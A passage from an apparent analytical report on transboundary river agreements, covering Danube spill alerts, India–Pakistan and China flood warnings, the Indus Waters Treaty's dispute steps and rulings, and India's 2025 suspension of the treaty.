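Each country has an alert centre staffed day and night. A factory, the police or a local water authority reports a spill to its country's centre, where experts look up the substance and estimate how far it will travel. If the spill could cause pollution across a border, or if the amount exceeds a threshold, the centre sends a standard message to the countries downstream. The threshold is lower for substances that are more dangerous to water.

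The receiving centres must confirm that they got the alert. They then decide whether to close drinking-water intakes, and the alert moves down the river ahead of the pollution. A computer model of the river predicts when the pollution will arrive. The Danube commission regularly sends test alerts to check whether every centre answers and how fast.

On 30 January 2000 a dam failed at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare, Romania, and released about 100,000 cubic metres of water containing cyanide. The cyanide reached Hungary's Tisza River and then the Danube. It killed huge numbers of fish, but a United Nations team concluded that prompt warnings and precautions downstream, including the temporary closure of a dam on the Tisza, had reduced the harm.

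Published thresholds are useful because frightened officials don't have to decide whether to send an alert. A Romanian official can warn Hungary without asking a minister whether doing so would be embarrassing. Because the rule is fixed in advance and leaves the sender no choice, sending an alert doesn't amount to admitting fault. The weak point is the first report, which still depends on a factory manager admitting to a spill. The Danube countries also mostly get along, so their system is good evidence about how to build an alarm but weak evidence about whether enemies would keep using one.

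### India's flood warnings after April 2025

India and Pakistan are a harder test. India stopped exchanging data under the Indus treaty when it suspended the treaty in April 2025. That August, heavy monsoon rain filled the rivers that flow from India into Pakistan, and on the 24th the Indian embassy in Islamabad warned Pakistan of a likely flood on the Tawi, a tributary of the Chenab. More warnings followed, and Pakistan evacuated large numbers of people from the riverbanks.

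India said it was sending the flood warnings on humanitarian grounds. It did not send them through the Indus commissioners, the treaty's channel for such messages, because that would have implied that the treaty was still working. Pakistan used the warnings but objected to the channel India used. Its officials also complained that India warned of a "high flood" without saying how much water was coming.

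India has continued this practice. Prokerala's *Baseless and technically untenable* (2026) reports that India promised in July 2026 to keep sharing high-flood data "as and when the situation arises". This lets India decide when a flood is serious enough to report, and it does not cover low flows. By then, according to Peoples' Review's *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute* (2026), Pakistan's commissioner had written to the Indian commissioner four times since the suspension about swings in the Chenab's flow, apparently without a reply.

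The lack of routine data soon led to a dispute. When the Chenab rose in July 2026, Pakistani media accused India of deliberately flooding the country. India blamed three days of intense rain and, as Hindustan Times' *Monsoon, not India* (2026) reports, pointed to a flood advisory from Pakistan's own forecasters. India was probably right about the rain, but a forecast of rain can't show what happened at an Indian dam. Daily reservoir figures, which the treaty entitles Pakistan to request, could have shown this, so India gave up its best defence by withholding them.

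### Why the warnings outlasted the data

The prediction based on the costs of each kind of exchange holds up fairly well. India stopped sharing routine data but kept sending emergency warnings. In August 2025, when both of its accords with India had lapsed, China similarly agreed to share river information in emergencies on humanitarian grounds. It has also sent Nepal daily updates since a glacier collapse and mudslide struck their border on 26 August 2026, although the two countries have not yet signed a data agreement, according to Xinhua's *China to continue hydrological information sharing with Nepal to support disaster response* (2026).

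Governments have a reason to behave like this, since a warning takes almost no effort and keeping quiet about a flood that drowns a village would badly damage their reputation. One exception was in 2017, when China sent India no data during a season of deadly floods. Shiv Nadar University's *China's Mega Dam in Tibet* disputes a Chinese diplomat's claim that China has repeatedly given India data in emergencies, though the 2018 warning to Arunachal Pradesh suggests the claim is at least partly true.

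Emergency warnings also get worse when the routine exchange stops. Engineers who receive readings twice a day know which readings are normal and notice when a message fails to arrive. If they hear from the other side only once a year, the contact details they have may be out of date. The disaster on the Nepal border destroyed the monitoring stations there, so China had to rebuild part of its network before it could watch for the next flood.

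It is less clear whether such an exchange should be legally binding. Manhas criticises the China–India accords for relying on goodwill, and they were easy to drop. The Sutlej accord let either side leave on 90 days' notice, and China could avoid giving notice by letting the five-year term run out. But India also stopped sending data under the Indus treaty, which is binding and has no expiry date or exit clause.

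One advantage of the looser accords was that they were easy to restart. China and India needed one meeting of experts to resume sharing data in 2018. India can't resume the full Indus exchange without seeming to concede that the treaty is still in force, so the exchange can't fully resume until a much larger dispute ends. Two pairs of countries are not much evidence, but they suggest putting emergency warnings in a separate agreement, with no expiry date, fixed thresholds and a communication line that both sides test. A government could still abandon that agreement, but suspending the main treaty would no longer cut the line automatically.

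## Settling disputes in steps

Two governments can agree on every measurement of a river and still disagree about whether a dam is legal. The Indus Waters Treaty sets out a fixed sequence of steps for resolving such disputes, from technical talks to binding arbitration. This process settled two hard cases, in 2007 and 2013. Since 2016 it has led to two parallel cases about the same two power plants, and India now takes part in neither.

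### The steps in the treaty

Article IX of the treaty gives three ordinary words special meanings, which the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* also uses. Any disagreement about the treaty starts as a "question", which the two commissioners try to settle. If they fail, it becomes a "difference". Either commissioner can then ask for a Neutral Expert if that commissioner thinks the matter is among the 23 mostly technical subjects listed in an annex, such as whether the design of an Indian power plant meets the treaty's limits.

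A difference becomes a "dispute" if it is not on the list, or if the expert decides it is not. The governments are then supposed to negotiate. Either can demand a Court of Arbitration if it thinks that the talks are failing or that the other has stalled for more than a month.

| | Neutral Expert | Court of Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One highly qualified engineer | Two members named by each government, plus a chair, an engineer and an international lawyer |
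| Who appoints if the governments can't agree | The World Bank, after consulting both | Outsiders picked by lot, such as the UN Secretary-General for the chair or the president of MIT for the engineer |
| What is binding | The decision on that particular matter, which also binds any court | The award on that dispute |
| Power to halt construction | None in the treaty | Yes, through interim measures |

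Neither government can block a step by refusing to appoint anyone. The court can sit with its three neutral members and two others, so a state that leaves its own two seats empty only loses influence. This procedure is much stronger than the emergency consultations in the Ganges treaty.

### Baglihar: a decision in metres

The first real test was the Baglihar dam, which India was building on the Chenab. Baglihar is a run-of-river plant, meaning it uses the river's flow more or less as it arrives. It may keep a small store of water, known as pondage, to generate more power at some hours than at others. Pakistan objected that the dam had large gates low in its wall and far more pondage than it needed, which would let India hold back the Chenab or release it in a surge.

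After years of talks in the commission, Pakistan asked for an expert in January 2005. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, who decided the case on 12 February 2007.

| Design point | India's design | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Large gates low in the dam | Included | Allowed |
| Pondage | 37.5 million cubic metres | 32.56 million |
| Height of the wall above the full water level | 4.5 m | 3 m |
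| Level of the intake for the turbines | 818 m above sea level | 821 m |

India won the point that mattered most. Lafitte accepted that the Chenab has so much silt and such large floods that a dam without low gates would be unsafe and would soon fill up, and he thought the treaty should be read in light of modern engineering. Pakistan won the other three points in the table, but by small amounts. On pondage, it had calculated that the plant needed only 6.22 million cubic metres, and Lafitte moved about a sixth of the way from India's figure to Pakistan's.

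Both governments accepted the ruling on the dam's design, but it left room for disputes over how India ran the dam. In 2008 Pakistan complained that India had cut the Chenab's flow while filling the new reservoir, and the commissioners did not close the matter until 2010.

### Kishenganga: a rule for later dams

The Kishenganga project raised a harder question. India planned to divert water from the Kishenganga, which Pakistan calls the Neelum, through a tunnel of about 23 km to a power station on another tributary of the Jhelum. The water would still reach Pakistan but would bypass the Neelum valley, where Pakistan was building its own power plant.

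Pakistan asked for arbitration in May 2010, and the two countries formed a seven-member court. Pakistan wanted it to rule on whether India could divert the river at all and whether India could clear silt by drawdown flushing, in which an operator opens the low gates and empties the reservoir so that the river scours the bottom. A plant designed to do this needs the kind of gates that worried Pakistan at Baglihar.

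In February 2013 the court allowed the diversion, largely because India had committed to its project before Pakistan had committed to the one downstream. But the court required India to leave some water in the river, and in its final award that December it set the minimum at 9 cubic metres a second. The court also banned drawdown flushing at Kishenganga and at later Indian run-of-river plants, except in an unforeseen emergency. India got its power station, and Pakistan got a minimum flow and a rule that would constrain dams India had not yet designed. The rule was probably worth more to Pakistan than the minimum flow.

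Relations were poor during this case, which began less than two years after gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai. Both sides still appeared in court, and India followed the ruling on the diversion when it built the plant. So settling disputes in steps could work between governments on bad terms, at least when each could expect to win something.

Lafitte, the engineer, had approved low gates at Baglihar on the grounds that silt had to be flushed out. The court then banned the main way of flushing it, and said his decision bound the parties only on Baglihar. This left a problem for disputes after 2013, because India had good reason to prefer engineers and Pakistan to prefer judges.

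### Two requests about the same dams

Pakistan had further objections to the design of the Kishenganga plant, and to Ratle, a larger plant India planned on the Chenab. India's foreign ministry says Pakistan asked for a Neutral Expert in 2015 and then withdrew the request. On 19 August 2016 Pakistan asked for a court instead. India asked for an expert on 4 October, according to the Court of Arbitration's *Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026).

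The World Bank now had two requests about the same plants. In December 2016 it paused both, saying it wanted to protect the treaty from contradictory rulings, and urged the two governments to agree on one route. They never did, and in 2022 the Bank let both cases go ahead. It appointed Michel Lino, a French dam engineer, as Neutral Expert that October, and Sean Murphy, an American law professor, became chair of the court.

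The pause favored India, because delay helps a side that is building more than a side that is objecting. India opened the Kishenganga plant in 2018, while nobody was hearing Pakistan's objections to it. *Indus Waters Treaty, 1960* (2022), a paper from the Islamabad Policy Research Institute, says the delay of almost six years did "irreparable damage to Pakistan", though it is hard to prove that the damage was irreparable.

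India named no members to the court and has never appeared before it, but it took part in the expert's case, including a joint visit to the sites in 2024.

### The gap in Article IX

India argues that the steps must come in order. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) sets out a version of this case, and the Embassy of India, Thimphu (2026), posted the same text. On this reading, a dispute exists only if the matter is not on the expert's list or the expert passes it up to the next step. Pakistan's objections were about gates, intakes and pondage, which are on the list, so India concludes there was no dispute for a court to hear. India adds that the treaty doesn't provide for two cases at once, and its foreign ministry, quoted in ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026), says the World Bank set up the court "in patent breach" of the treaty.

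Pakistan argues that its objections were legal because they concerned what the treaty means. In its request for arbitration, quoted in *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement* (Ziegler, 2026), Pakistan accuses India of designing plants that would let it "control and manipulate flows". An expert could settle the issue for only one plant at a time, and India plans many more. Pakistan also points out that its request came first.

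The wording allows both readings because of three weaknesses:

- A difference goes to an expert if it is on the list "in the opinion of either Commissioner", so each side can sort the same objection differently.
- The expert decides whether a matter belongs with the expert, and the court decides whether it belongs with the court. Nobody decides between them.
- The treaty bars the court route while an expert is dealing with a difference, but it doesn't cover the case where both sides have made requests and nobody has been appointed.

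The World Bank could have closed the gap if it had the authority to choose which process comes first. Its position, as summarised in Aceris Law's *Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration* (2026), is that the treaty doesn't give it that authority. The treaty also appears to contain nothing that let the Bank pause the processes.

Pakistan's reading of the text is somewhat stronger than India's. Article IX sends a difference to an expert only "at the request of either Commissioner", and no such request was pending when Pakistan asked for a court. India had raised a similar objection to Pakistan's flushing claim in the Kishenganga case, and that court rejected it because India had never asked for an expert. But if Pakistan's reading is right, whoever files first picks the forum, which is odd for a process meant to move in steps. India can also fairly say that Pakistan dropped its request for an expert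 after seeing what a court might give it.

### The court rules without India

The court unanimously rejected India's objections in July 2023. It then had to judge technical questions with only Pakistan taking part, so it ordered Pakistan to hand over several categories of papers from its own files and considered what India had argued in the commission and in the two earlier cases. It also visited a Pakistani run-of-river plant on the Neelum to see how such plants work.

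The court issued its first ruling on the merits on 8 August 2025. It found that India's general duty is to "let flow" the western rivers, according to *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), a press release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which acts as the court's secretariat. Power plants are an exception to that duty, so the limits on them must be read strictly. The court then interpreted the treaty's rules on low outlets, gates, turbine intakes and the height of the dam wall. India must follow those rules rather than "best practices" in dam engineering, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* (2025) reported. Lafitte had taken nearly the opposite approach at Baglihar.

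The second ruling, on 15 May 2026, dealt with pondage. The treaty caps a plant's pondage at twice what it needs to produce its "firm power", the power available from the river at its driest. What a plant needs depends on when it plans to run. Suppose the river brings 100 cubic metres a second in the driest ten days:

| Planned running time | Flow through the turbines (cubic metres a second) | Water stored each day (million cubic metres) | Maximum pondage (million cubic metres) |
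|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours a day | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 hours a day | 200 | 4.32 | 8.64 |
| 6 hours a day | 400 | 6.48 | 12.96 |

The river is the same in every row. A designer can justify a bigger reservoir by claiming that the plant will have bigger turbines and run for fewer hours, and nobody can disprove the claim until the plant is running.

The court therefore required India's forecasts of turbine capacity and running hours to be "realistic, well-founded, and defensible", and to match how the plant will actually operate. It will presume that a forecast complies if the plant runs at peak demand and spreads its output over the week to match the grid's needs. India must produce supporting data for any other pattern. The design must also allow for any water that has to stay in the river to prevent serious environmental harm in Pakistan.

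Pakistan's government welcomed the award as confirming that the treaty places "substantive limits" on India's control of the water, according to Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration's Supplemental Award on Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). The ruling helps Pakistan, but it still lets India build plants that store water for the evening peak, which is what most of these plants are for. India called the award "null and void".

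### The expert carries on too

Lino, the expert, decided in January 2025 that he had the power to rule on the points India had raised, and India's government welcomed the decision. Three months later India suspended the treaty, and it then stopped taking part in the case before him. This weakens the idea that a better-drafted Article IX would have kept India in the dispute process, because India had asked for this expert and had won the argument about his powers. The gap in the drafting explains the years lost between 2016 and 2022, but not why India left in 2025.

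The case is continuing without India. In a letter of December 2025, published in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* (2025), Lino turned down Pakistan's request for a partial decision on Ratle by mid-June 2026. Pakistan wanted a decision before the concrete work went too far. According to a schedule India supplied before it withdrew, the main gate structures would be finished by February 2027, and Pakistan's commissioner said that undoing the work then would be "difficult, expensive and potentially impossible". Lino replied that the parts of a dam depend on each other, that pondage should be decided first, and that saving a few months was not worth the risk of a bad decision. *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026) gives July 2027 as the expected date of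 the final decision.

So far the two bodies have avoided contradicting each other. The court has ruled on the general meaning of the treaty and left the details of the two plants for later, while the expert, Lino, works on them. But this division of labour depends on their good sense, because the court holds that its interpretations control what later experts do, while the treaty makes an expert's decision binding on the court. If Lino approves a gate that conflicts with the court's interpretation, each government will have a ruling to cite against the other.

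### What to write differently

The easiest fix is to name a gatekeeper who decides within, say, sixty days whether an objection goes to an expert or to a court. The losing side can still reject the gatekeeper's choice, so it helps if the two governments pick the person years in advance, before either knows whom the first decision will favor. Without a gatekeeper, the treaty should at least include a rule that the first valid request determines the forum. That rule would encourage each side to rush to file, but it would have prevented the pause.

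A drafter could also replace the choice between experts and judges with one panel of engineers and lawyers that hears every objection, since most objections to a dam are both technical and legal. Lafitte's decision was quick and detailed, and it gave both sides something, but it left them to argue over the next dam from scratch. The court produced a general rule, which reduces the number of future disputes but makes losing a ruling far more damaging. The Indus court already includes an engineer, so a combined panel would be a small change.

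It is harder to say whether a party should be able to block a step. The Indus treaty gives neither side a veto, and Aceris Law is right that staying away doesn't stop a case. But India has stayed away and ignored every ruling since 2023, so the awards Pakistan has won haven't visibly changed any Indian dam. If India had been able to veto the case, Pakistan would have no legal findings to show other governments or lenders, though India might have been less hostile to the process. On balance, a process without vetoes seems better for the weaker party, as long as nobody expects it to restrain a government that has decided to leave.

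The treaty sets short deadlines for appointing people and almost none for deciding anything. An expert must decide "as soon as possible", and the results have varied a lot:

| Case | Request | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baglihar, expert | January 2005 | February 2007 | About 2 years |
| Kishenganga, court | May 2010 | December 2013 | About 3½ years |
| Kishenganga and Ratle, court | August 2016 | August 2025, first ruling on the merits | 9 years |
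| Kishenganga and Ratle, expert | October 2016 | Expected July 2027 | Nearly 11 years |

If a state keeps the gain from a violation until there is a ruling, a slow ruling has the same effect as a long detection lag in the model. With the invented payoffs of the two equal states, a nine-year wait requires a yearly δ of about 0.93. A deadline can prevent an appointing body from delaying a request for six years, though it can't shorten the time an engineer needs to understand a dam.

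Slow rulings matter less if construction stops in the meantime, but an automatic stop would let the downstream state delay any dam by objecting to it. India already suspects Pakistan of using objections this way. The Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Kishenganga Arbitration* (2011) took a sensible middle course by letting India continue with the tunnel and the power station and barring only permanent works in the riverbed that could prevent the river from returning to its natural channel. In August 2026 the present court similarly restricted some of the concrete work at Ratle until 90 days after Lino's decision.

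A new treaty could adopt that approach from the start by allowing a freeze on only the disputed parts, and only until a fixed date. It should also let whichever body hears the case first order the freeze. The Indus treaty gives that power only to the court, so a state that takes its objection to an engineer, as Pakistan did over Baglihar, has no clear way to halt construction while it waits.

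## How the Indus Waters Treaty was suspended in 2025 and what continued

India does not recognise the court that issued the order limiting work at Ratle, and says it no longer has to follow the treaty under which the court acted. It suspended the whole treaty on 23 April 2025, the day after a terrorist attack in Kashmir. Since then, India has stopped sharing routine data and arguing its cases, but the rivers have kept flowing to Pakistan much as before.

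### The pressure before 2025

India had threatened to use the rivers against Pakistan at least twice before. After militants killed Indian soldiers at an army base in Uri in September 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi reportedly told officials that blood and water could not flow together, and India put off meetings of the Indus commission. The meetings resumed in March 2017. After a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in February 2019, a minister said India would stop its unused water in the eastern rivers from flowing into Pakistan. The treaty had always allowed this, so the threat was milder than it sounded. *Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance* (2026), published in the Hindu nationalist magazine Organiser, argues that repeated attacks like these wore out India's patience.

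India also had complaints about the treaty itself. In 2023 and 2024, it sent Pakistan formal notices asking to modify the treaty (The Express Tribune, 2026). India cited changes since 1960, such as a larger population and the need for clean energy. Uttam Kumar Sinha, a water scholar at a defence think tank in New Delhi, told the magazine Open that Pakistan's objections to Indian dams had made it very hard for India to draw even the "limited benefits" the treaty allowed (*Operation Sindoor Anniversary*).

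The commission was not much help with any of this, because by April 2025 it had apparently gone almost three years without a meeting.

### The attack and India's two explanations

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and said it was willing to take part in a neutral investigation. The next day India announced diplomatic and economic measures, including putting the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and permanently gave up supporting cross-border terrorism.

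The letter India sent to Pakistan a day later gives a rather different explanation. The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) reproduces it in full. The letter first mentions India's requests to modify the treaty, then population and clean energy, and only then terrorism, which it says has kept India from fully using its rights under the treaty. It also accuses Pakistan of breaching the treaty by refusing to negotiate, and it leaves out the condition India had announced the day before.

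India's public demand was about terrorism, but its diplomatic letter was largely about the treaty's terms, so Pakistan concluded that India was using the attack to force a renegotiation. South Asian Voices describes the suspension as a response to the attack and probably also a strategic decision to renegotiate. That seems right, since India had been asking for new terms for two years before the Pahalgam attack.

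The public condition is also very hard to meet. It does not specify what Pakistan must do, by when, or who would judge whether it had done enough. Pakistan denies supporting terrorism, so a promise to stop would look like a confession. When the United States used tariffs to get water from Mexico, it asked for a number of acre-feet, and both countries could check the gauges. India's use of issue linkage has no comparable measure. This may suit India, because it can decide when the condition has been met, but it gives Pakistan little reason to make a difficult concession that India might call insufficient.

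Pakistan replied on 8 May that "abeyance" had no meaning in international law and that the treaty remained in force. It said that if India believed Pakistan had breached the treaty, India could bring a case, and Pakistan would help set up a court "without delay". A month later, Pakistan had received no answer. In the meantime, the two countries had fought for several days and agreed a ceasefire on 10 May. After the ceasefire, Modi told the nation that "Water and blood cannot flow together", the German broadcaster DW reported.

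### What the treaty says about leaving

Article XII lets the two governments modify the treaty by ratifying a new one. The treaty stays in force "until terminated by a duly ratified treaty concluded for that purpose". It has no clause on suspension, as Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, said in May 2025. He added that replacing the treaty would require both countries to agree.

Sinha defends India's position by noting that the treaty has no exit clause. The treaty also predates the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out when a state may leave a treaty, and India has not signed that convention. Sinha concludes that the treaty's survival depends entirely on the will of both nations.

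That argument helps India less than it seems. If both nations must agree to end the treaty, India can't end it alone. And if the Vienna rules don't apply, India can't use the justifications those rules allow, including the "fundamental changes in the circumstances" it cited in its letter. But many of the rules are also customary law, which applies to states that never signed the convention. Under the Indus treaty, its courts must use customary law where they need it.

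The word "abeyance" let India stop performing its duties without choosing a legal ground that a court could test. Up to June 2025, India's statements did not use the term "suspension" or cite the Vienna Convention's rules on it. Pakistan called this "destructive ambiguity". The wording also left India room to return to the treaty, which a formal termination would have made harder.

### The June 2025 ruling

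In May 2025 the Court of Arbitration asked both governments whether the suspension affected its power to continue the arbitration over India's power plants. If suspending the treaty also suspended its courts, India could have ended the case just by announcing the suspension. Only Pakistan responded to the court's question, with a long answer.

On 27 June the court unanimously decided to continue the case. Its power to hear the case depended on the situation when Pakistan filed it in August 2016, and one side could not remove that power later by acting alone. Otherwise any government that expected to lose could suspend a treaty and then claim that no court could rule on the suspension. India had lost a similar argument against Pakistan at the International Court of Justice in 1972, in a dispute over aviation treaties.

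The court applied the same rule to the separate case before Michel Lino, the Neutral Expert. India had started that case but could not end it alone. The court chose not to decide what "abeyance" meant or whether India had any legal excuse for it.

India called the ruling a "charade at Pakistan's behest". According to Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India’s IWT suspension*, India's foreign ministry also said the country was "no longer bound to perform any of its obligations" while the treaty was in abeyance. This statement was much clearer than the April letter, and the position it describes is hard to distinguish from suspension.

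### The August 2026 award

In March 2026 Pakistan asked the court to decide the larger question. The court held a three-day hearing that ended on 28 April, and India did not respond to its invitation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). The judges worked out India's case from its letters and public statements.

On 31 August they ruled unanimously that the suspension was not permissible and had no legal effect. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) sets out how the court dealt with each possible justification:

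| Possible justification | Why the court rejected it |
|---|---|
| India is sovereign | No rule lets a state drop a treaty on that ground |
| Pakistan refused to renegotiate | The treaty doesn't require either side to negotiate changes, and letters showed Pakistan was willing to talk |
| Pakistan's objections obstructed Indian dams | The treaty gives Pakistan the right to object and to start a case |
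| Pakistan sponsors terrorism | Even if true, this would not breach a treaty that deals only with water |
| Circumstances have changed since 1960 | The changes were foreseeable, were not central to the deal, or did not radically alter India's duties |
| The two countries are in armed conflict | They were not at the time, and this kind of treaty continues during a conflict |
| The suspension is a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise illegal act to make another state obey the law | It did not meet the conditions, partly because it disabled the dispute process and made it hard to resume the treaty |

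The court also found no evidence that terrorism had stopped India from building power plants on the western rivers, since India had built many and was building more. This is a strong reply to the claim in India's letter. But it doesn't address India's broader complaint that the treaty requires it to keep delivering water to a country it accuses of killing its citizens. The treaty gives India no remedy for that, and the court could not create one.

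India did not take part in the proceedings, so nobody presented its case properly. An Indian lawyer might have put more emphasis on melting glaciers, for example. That probably would not have changed the result, because courts very rarely accept changed circumstances as a reason to leave a treaty.

The same day, the court ordered India not to pour concrete above specified levels in the Ratle dam's wall or power intake until 90 days after Lino's final decision. If he decides in July 2027 as expected, the limit will last until about October. The court acted because India's own schedule would have the main concrete in place before Lino ruled. It also told India to resume reporting any changes to that schedule.

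Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that the court rejected some of Pakistan's requests. The court refused to declare that India was building at its own risk, or to order a return to full compliance while it was still considering the treaty's status.

### Why India rejects the rulings

India still argues that the World Bank had no right to set up the court. It also says the court has no power over its "sovereign decisions" and that the rulings will not affect its projects, according to The Wire.

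The claim about sovereignty is weak, because India accepted in 1960 that the awards of such a court would be "final and binding". ThePrint reports that an award binds only if both sides agreed to how the tribunal was set up, but the clause the court quotes contains no such condition. Under Article XII, the treaty continues until both governments end it, even if India is right that the court is illegal.

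None of this can make India comply. Shanthie Mariet D'Souza, a South Asia analyst, said that nothing changes materially for New Delhi (Krishnan, 2026, *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*). Pakistan's former Indus commissioner, Jamaat Ali Shah, suggested that development banks could refuse to fund Indian dams, but conceded that India was paying for them itself (Bhutta, 2026, *Hague court upends India's IWT move*).

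Pakistan circulated a letter about the award to members of the United Nations Security Council, and India dismissed the letter on 22 September, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026). Sinha told the magazine that such appeals win Pakistan sympathy, which can bring aid. By October, however, India's terms had not changed.

### What is still law and what has stopped

The only court that has ruled on the question found that the treaty has survived legally. India disputes this but doesn't claim to have terminated the treaty, so a future Indian government could resume it without negotiating or ratifying anything.

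Operational survival is a different matter:

| Activity | Since April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meetings of the commissioners | None, and probably none since May 2022 |
| Routine river data from India | Stopped |
| Flood warnings from India | Continue, but outside the treaty |
| Letters between the commissioners | Pakistan writes and India does not appear to answer |
| Arbitration | Continues without India, which had never taken part |
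| Neutral Expert's case | Continues without India, which had started it |

Only the parts of the treaty that outsiders run still work. A court can hear one side and issue an award, but the commission has one engineer from each country and can't meet if either stays away. The drafters gave it no neutral members, which suited two suspicious governments in 1960 but let India stop the commission's work by not attending.

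### How much water has moved

India has probably interfered with the Chenab for short periods. Pakistan gave the court flow readings that it says show two large swings, one at the start of May 2025 and another from late May into June. It blamed the swings on India emptying and refilling the Baglihar reservoir. The water also carried bursts of sediment, which suggests that India was flushing silt out through the dam's low gates. Pakistan's commissioner asked for an explanation on 27 May and had received no reply two weeks later.

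The court recorded these claims in its June 2025 award without deciding whether they were true. Chatham House (2026) also says India restricted the flow for short periods after the suspension. If Pakistan's account is right, India broke the treaty's limits on how it may operate its plants.

The amounts of water were small compared with the rivers' flow. If the Chenab is flowing at 1,000 cubic metres a second, the pondage that Lafitte allowed at Baglihar equals about nine hours of flow. Emptying and refilling the rest of the reservoir takes longer. The water eventually reaches Pakistan, but a canal that runs low for several days in the planting season can damage a crop.

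India has gained very little water for its own use. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) reports that India could use little more of the western rivers without new reservoirs. In practice, the treaty's division of the water has survived so far, but its rules on operating dams probably have not.

### Why India can't turn off the rivers

India can keep water from Pakistan only by storing or diverting it, and it has little infrastructure on the western rivers that can do either. Its run-of-river plants there can change when the water arrives but have little effect on how much arrives in a year.

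India is far from being able to stop the rivers. The Quint puts Pakistan's entitlement at 117 billion cubic metres a year and estimates that storing it all would take 30 reservoirs the size of the one at Tehri, one of India's largest dams. But holding back a small part of the flow at the wrong time would be enough to hurt Pakistan.

The treaty allows India to store about 4.4 billion cubic metres of water on the western rivers, less than 4% of Pakistan's entitlement. Sinha acknowledges in Business Standard's *Troubled waters* that India has not fully used its entitlements on these rivers. India could therefore have built more without breaking the treaty, so the treaty can't be the only reason it lacks reservoirs today. Large dams there are slow and expensive to build because the mountains are steep and the rivers are full of silt.

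India is now trying to build faster. *India's Chenab Push Explained* (Vatsa, 2026) discusses power projects at Ratle, Pakal Dul, Kiru and Kwar, and a tunnel to link the Chenab to the Beas. *Pakistan Threatens War As India Accelerates Indus Strategy* (Tomar, 2026) describes this as a move from diplomatic signals to construction.

The power projects and the tunnel would have different effects. Several dams in a row on one river would still pass nearly all the water on to Pakistan, but they would give India more control over when it arrives, particularly if India filled or emptied them together. Indian officials have aimed to finish Pakal Dul and Kiru around the end of 2026, and Kwar and Ratle in 2028, though big Himalayan dams are usually finished late.

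The tunnel worries Pakistan more because it would permanently move water from the Chenab into one of India's own rivers. Pakistan warned in June 2026 that this could be an "Act of War", according to Pakistan Today's *India Builds Chenab Diversion Dams, Pakistan Warns War* (2026). But one tunnel would divert only part of one river. Sinha told Krishnan that large storage and diversion works would take years or decades, so India probably can't cut Pakistan's yearly supply substantially before the 2030s.

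Suspending the treaty therefore gained India almost no water, but it let the government show voters that it had punished Pakistan the day after a massacre. In the model's terms, the crisis raised T through politics, while P was already high.

### Failure, delay or linkage

Some evidence suggests the treaty's design failed. The commission had stopped meeting before the attack, and the treaty gave India no way to get new terms without Pakistan's consent. The dispute process had produced two cases about the same dams. India had little to lose by leaving once the sponsors' money had been spent. The Express Tribune also reports a criticism that dividing the rivers so rigidly encouraged both countries to see one side's gain in water as the other's loss.

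The treaty lasted almost 65 years and through three wars before India suspended it, and few agreements between enemies do as well. This record can also be read as a success that eventually ended, but that reading credits the treaty for India's restraint in those wars. The treaty doesn't deserve much of that credit, because India lacked the dams to do much harm on the western rivers at the time.

The third explanation is that the treaty was only meant to deal with water and could not withstand being linked to terrorism. None of its procedures can settle an accusation of terrorism, and the court confirmed in its award that the treaty doesn't cover the subject. A better commission or faster arbitration would not have prevented the attack at Pahalgam or reduced the pressure on Modi afterwards.

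Linkage clearly explains why the suspension followed the Pahalgam attack, but not why India hadn't responded this way to earlier attacks. The Mumbai attack of 2008 killed more than six times as many people, and India kept to the treaty afterwards. By 2025, Indian politics had become much less tolerant of restraint towards Pakistan, and India had also become unhappy with the treaty's terms and its courts. Most likely, the Pahalgam attack provided the occasion, and India's old complaints made the treaty an attractive target.

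A nuclear agreement between India and Pakistan gives some support to this. The two countries have swapped lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them, and they did so again in January 2026. India kept this agreement, which protects both sides about equally and takes almost no effort to follow, but suspended the water treaty, which it had wanted to change for years. One comparison can't prove much, though, and India may have kept the nuclear agreement because nuclear sites are a far more dangerous subject than river data.

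Better evidence would come from four places:

- **The terms of any return.** If India resumed the treaty unchanged after a deal on terrorism, that would favour the linkage explanation. If it still insisted on new water terms, the complaints about the design would look more important. A diplomat quoted by DW imagines a "grand bargain" covering both, which would unfortunately leave the question open.
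- **Indian cabinet papers from before the attack.** A plan to suspend the treaty that dated from 2024 would show that Pahalgam was mainly the occasion.
- **Indian records from 1965 and 1971.** If ministers considered cutting off water and decided against it because of the treaty, the design deserves real credit for the delay. If engineers told them it could not be done, geography deserves more of it.
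- **How India runs its new dams.** Once it can hold back more water, continued restraint would be much better evidence that the treaty's limits still matter to it than its restraint has been so far.

The cabinet papers may stay secret for decades, but satellite images of the construction at Ratle will provide evidence sooner. India had scheduled the main gate structures to be finished by February 2027. If the wall stops at the court's limit, India may be following an order that it says does not exist, though an ordinary construction delay would look much the same in the images.

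## Judging how much treaty design matters

Satellite images of Ratle may show whether India still respects one of the treaty's limits, but not how much the clauses did to keep India in the treaty for 65 years, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Political scientists have instead compared hundreds of treaties to check whether those with certain clauses did better.

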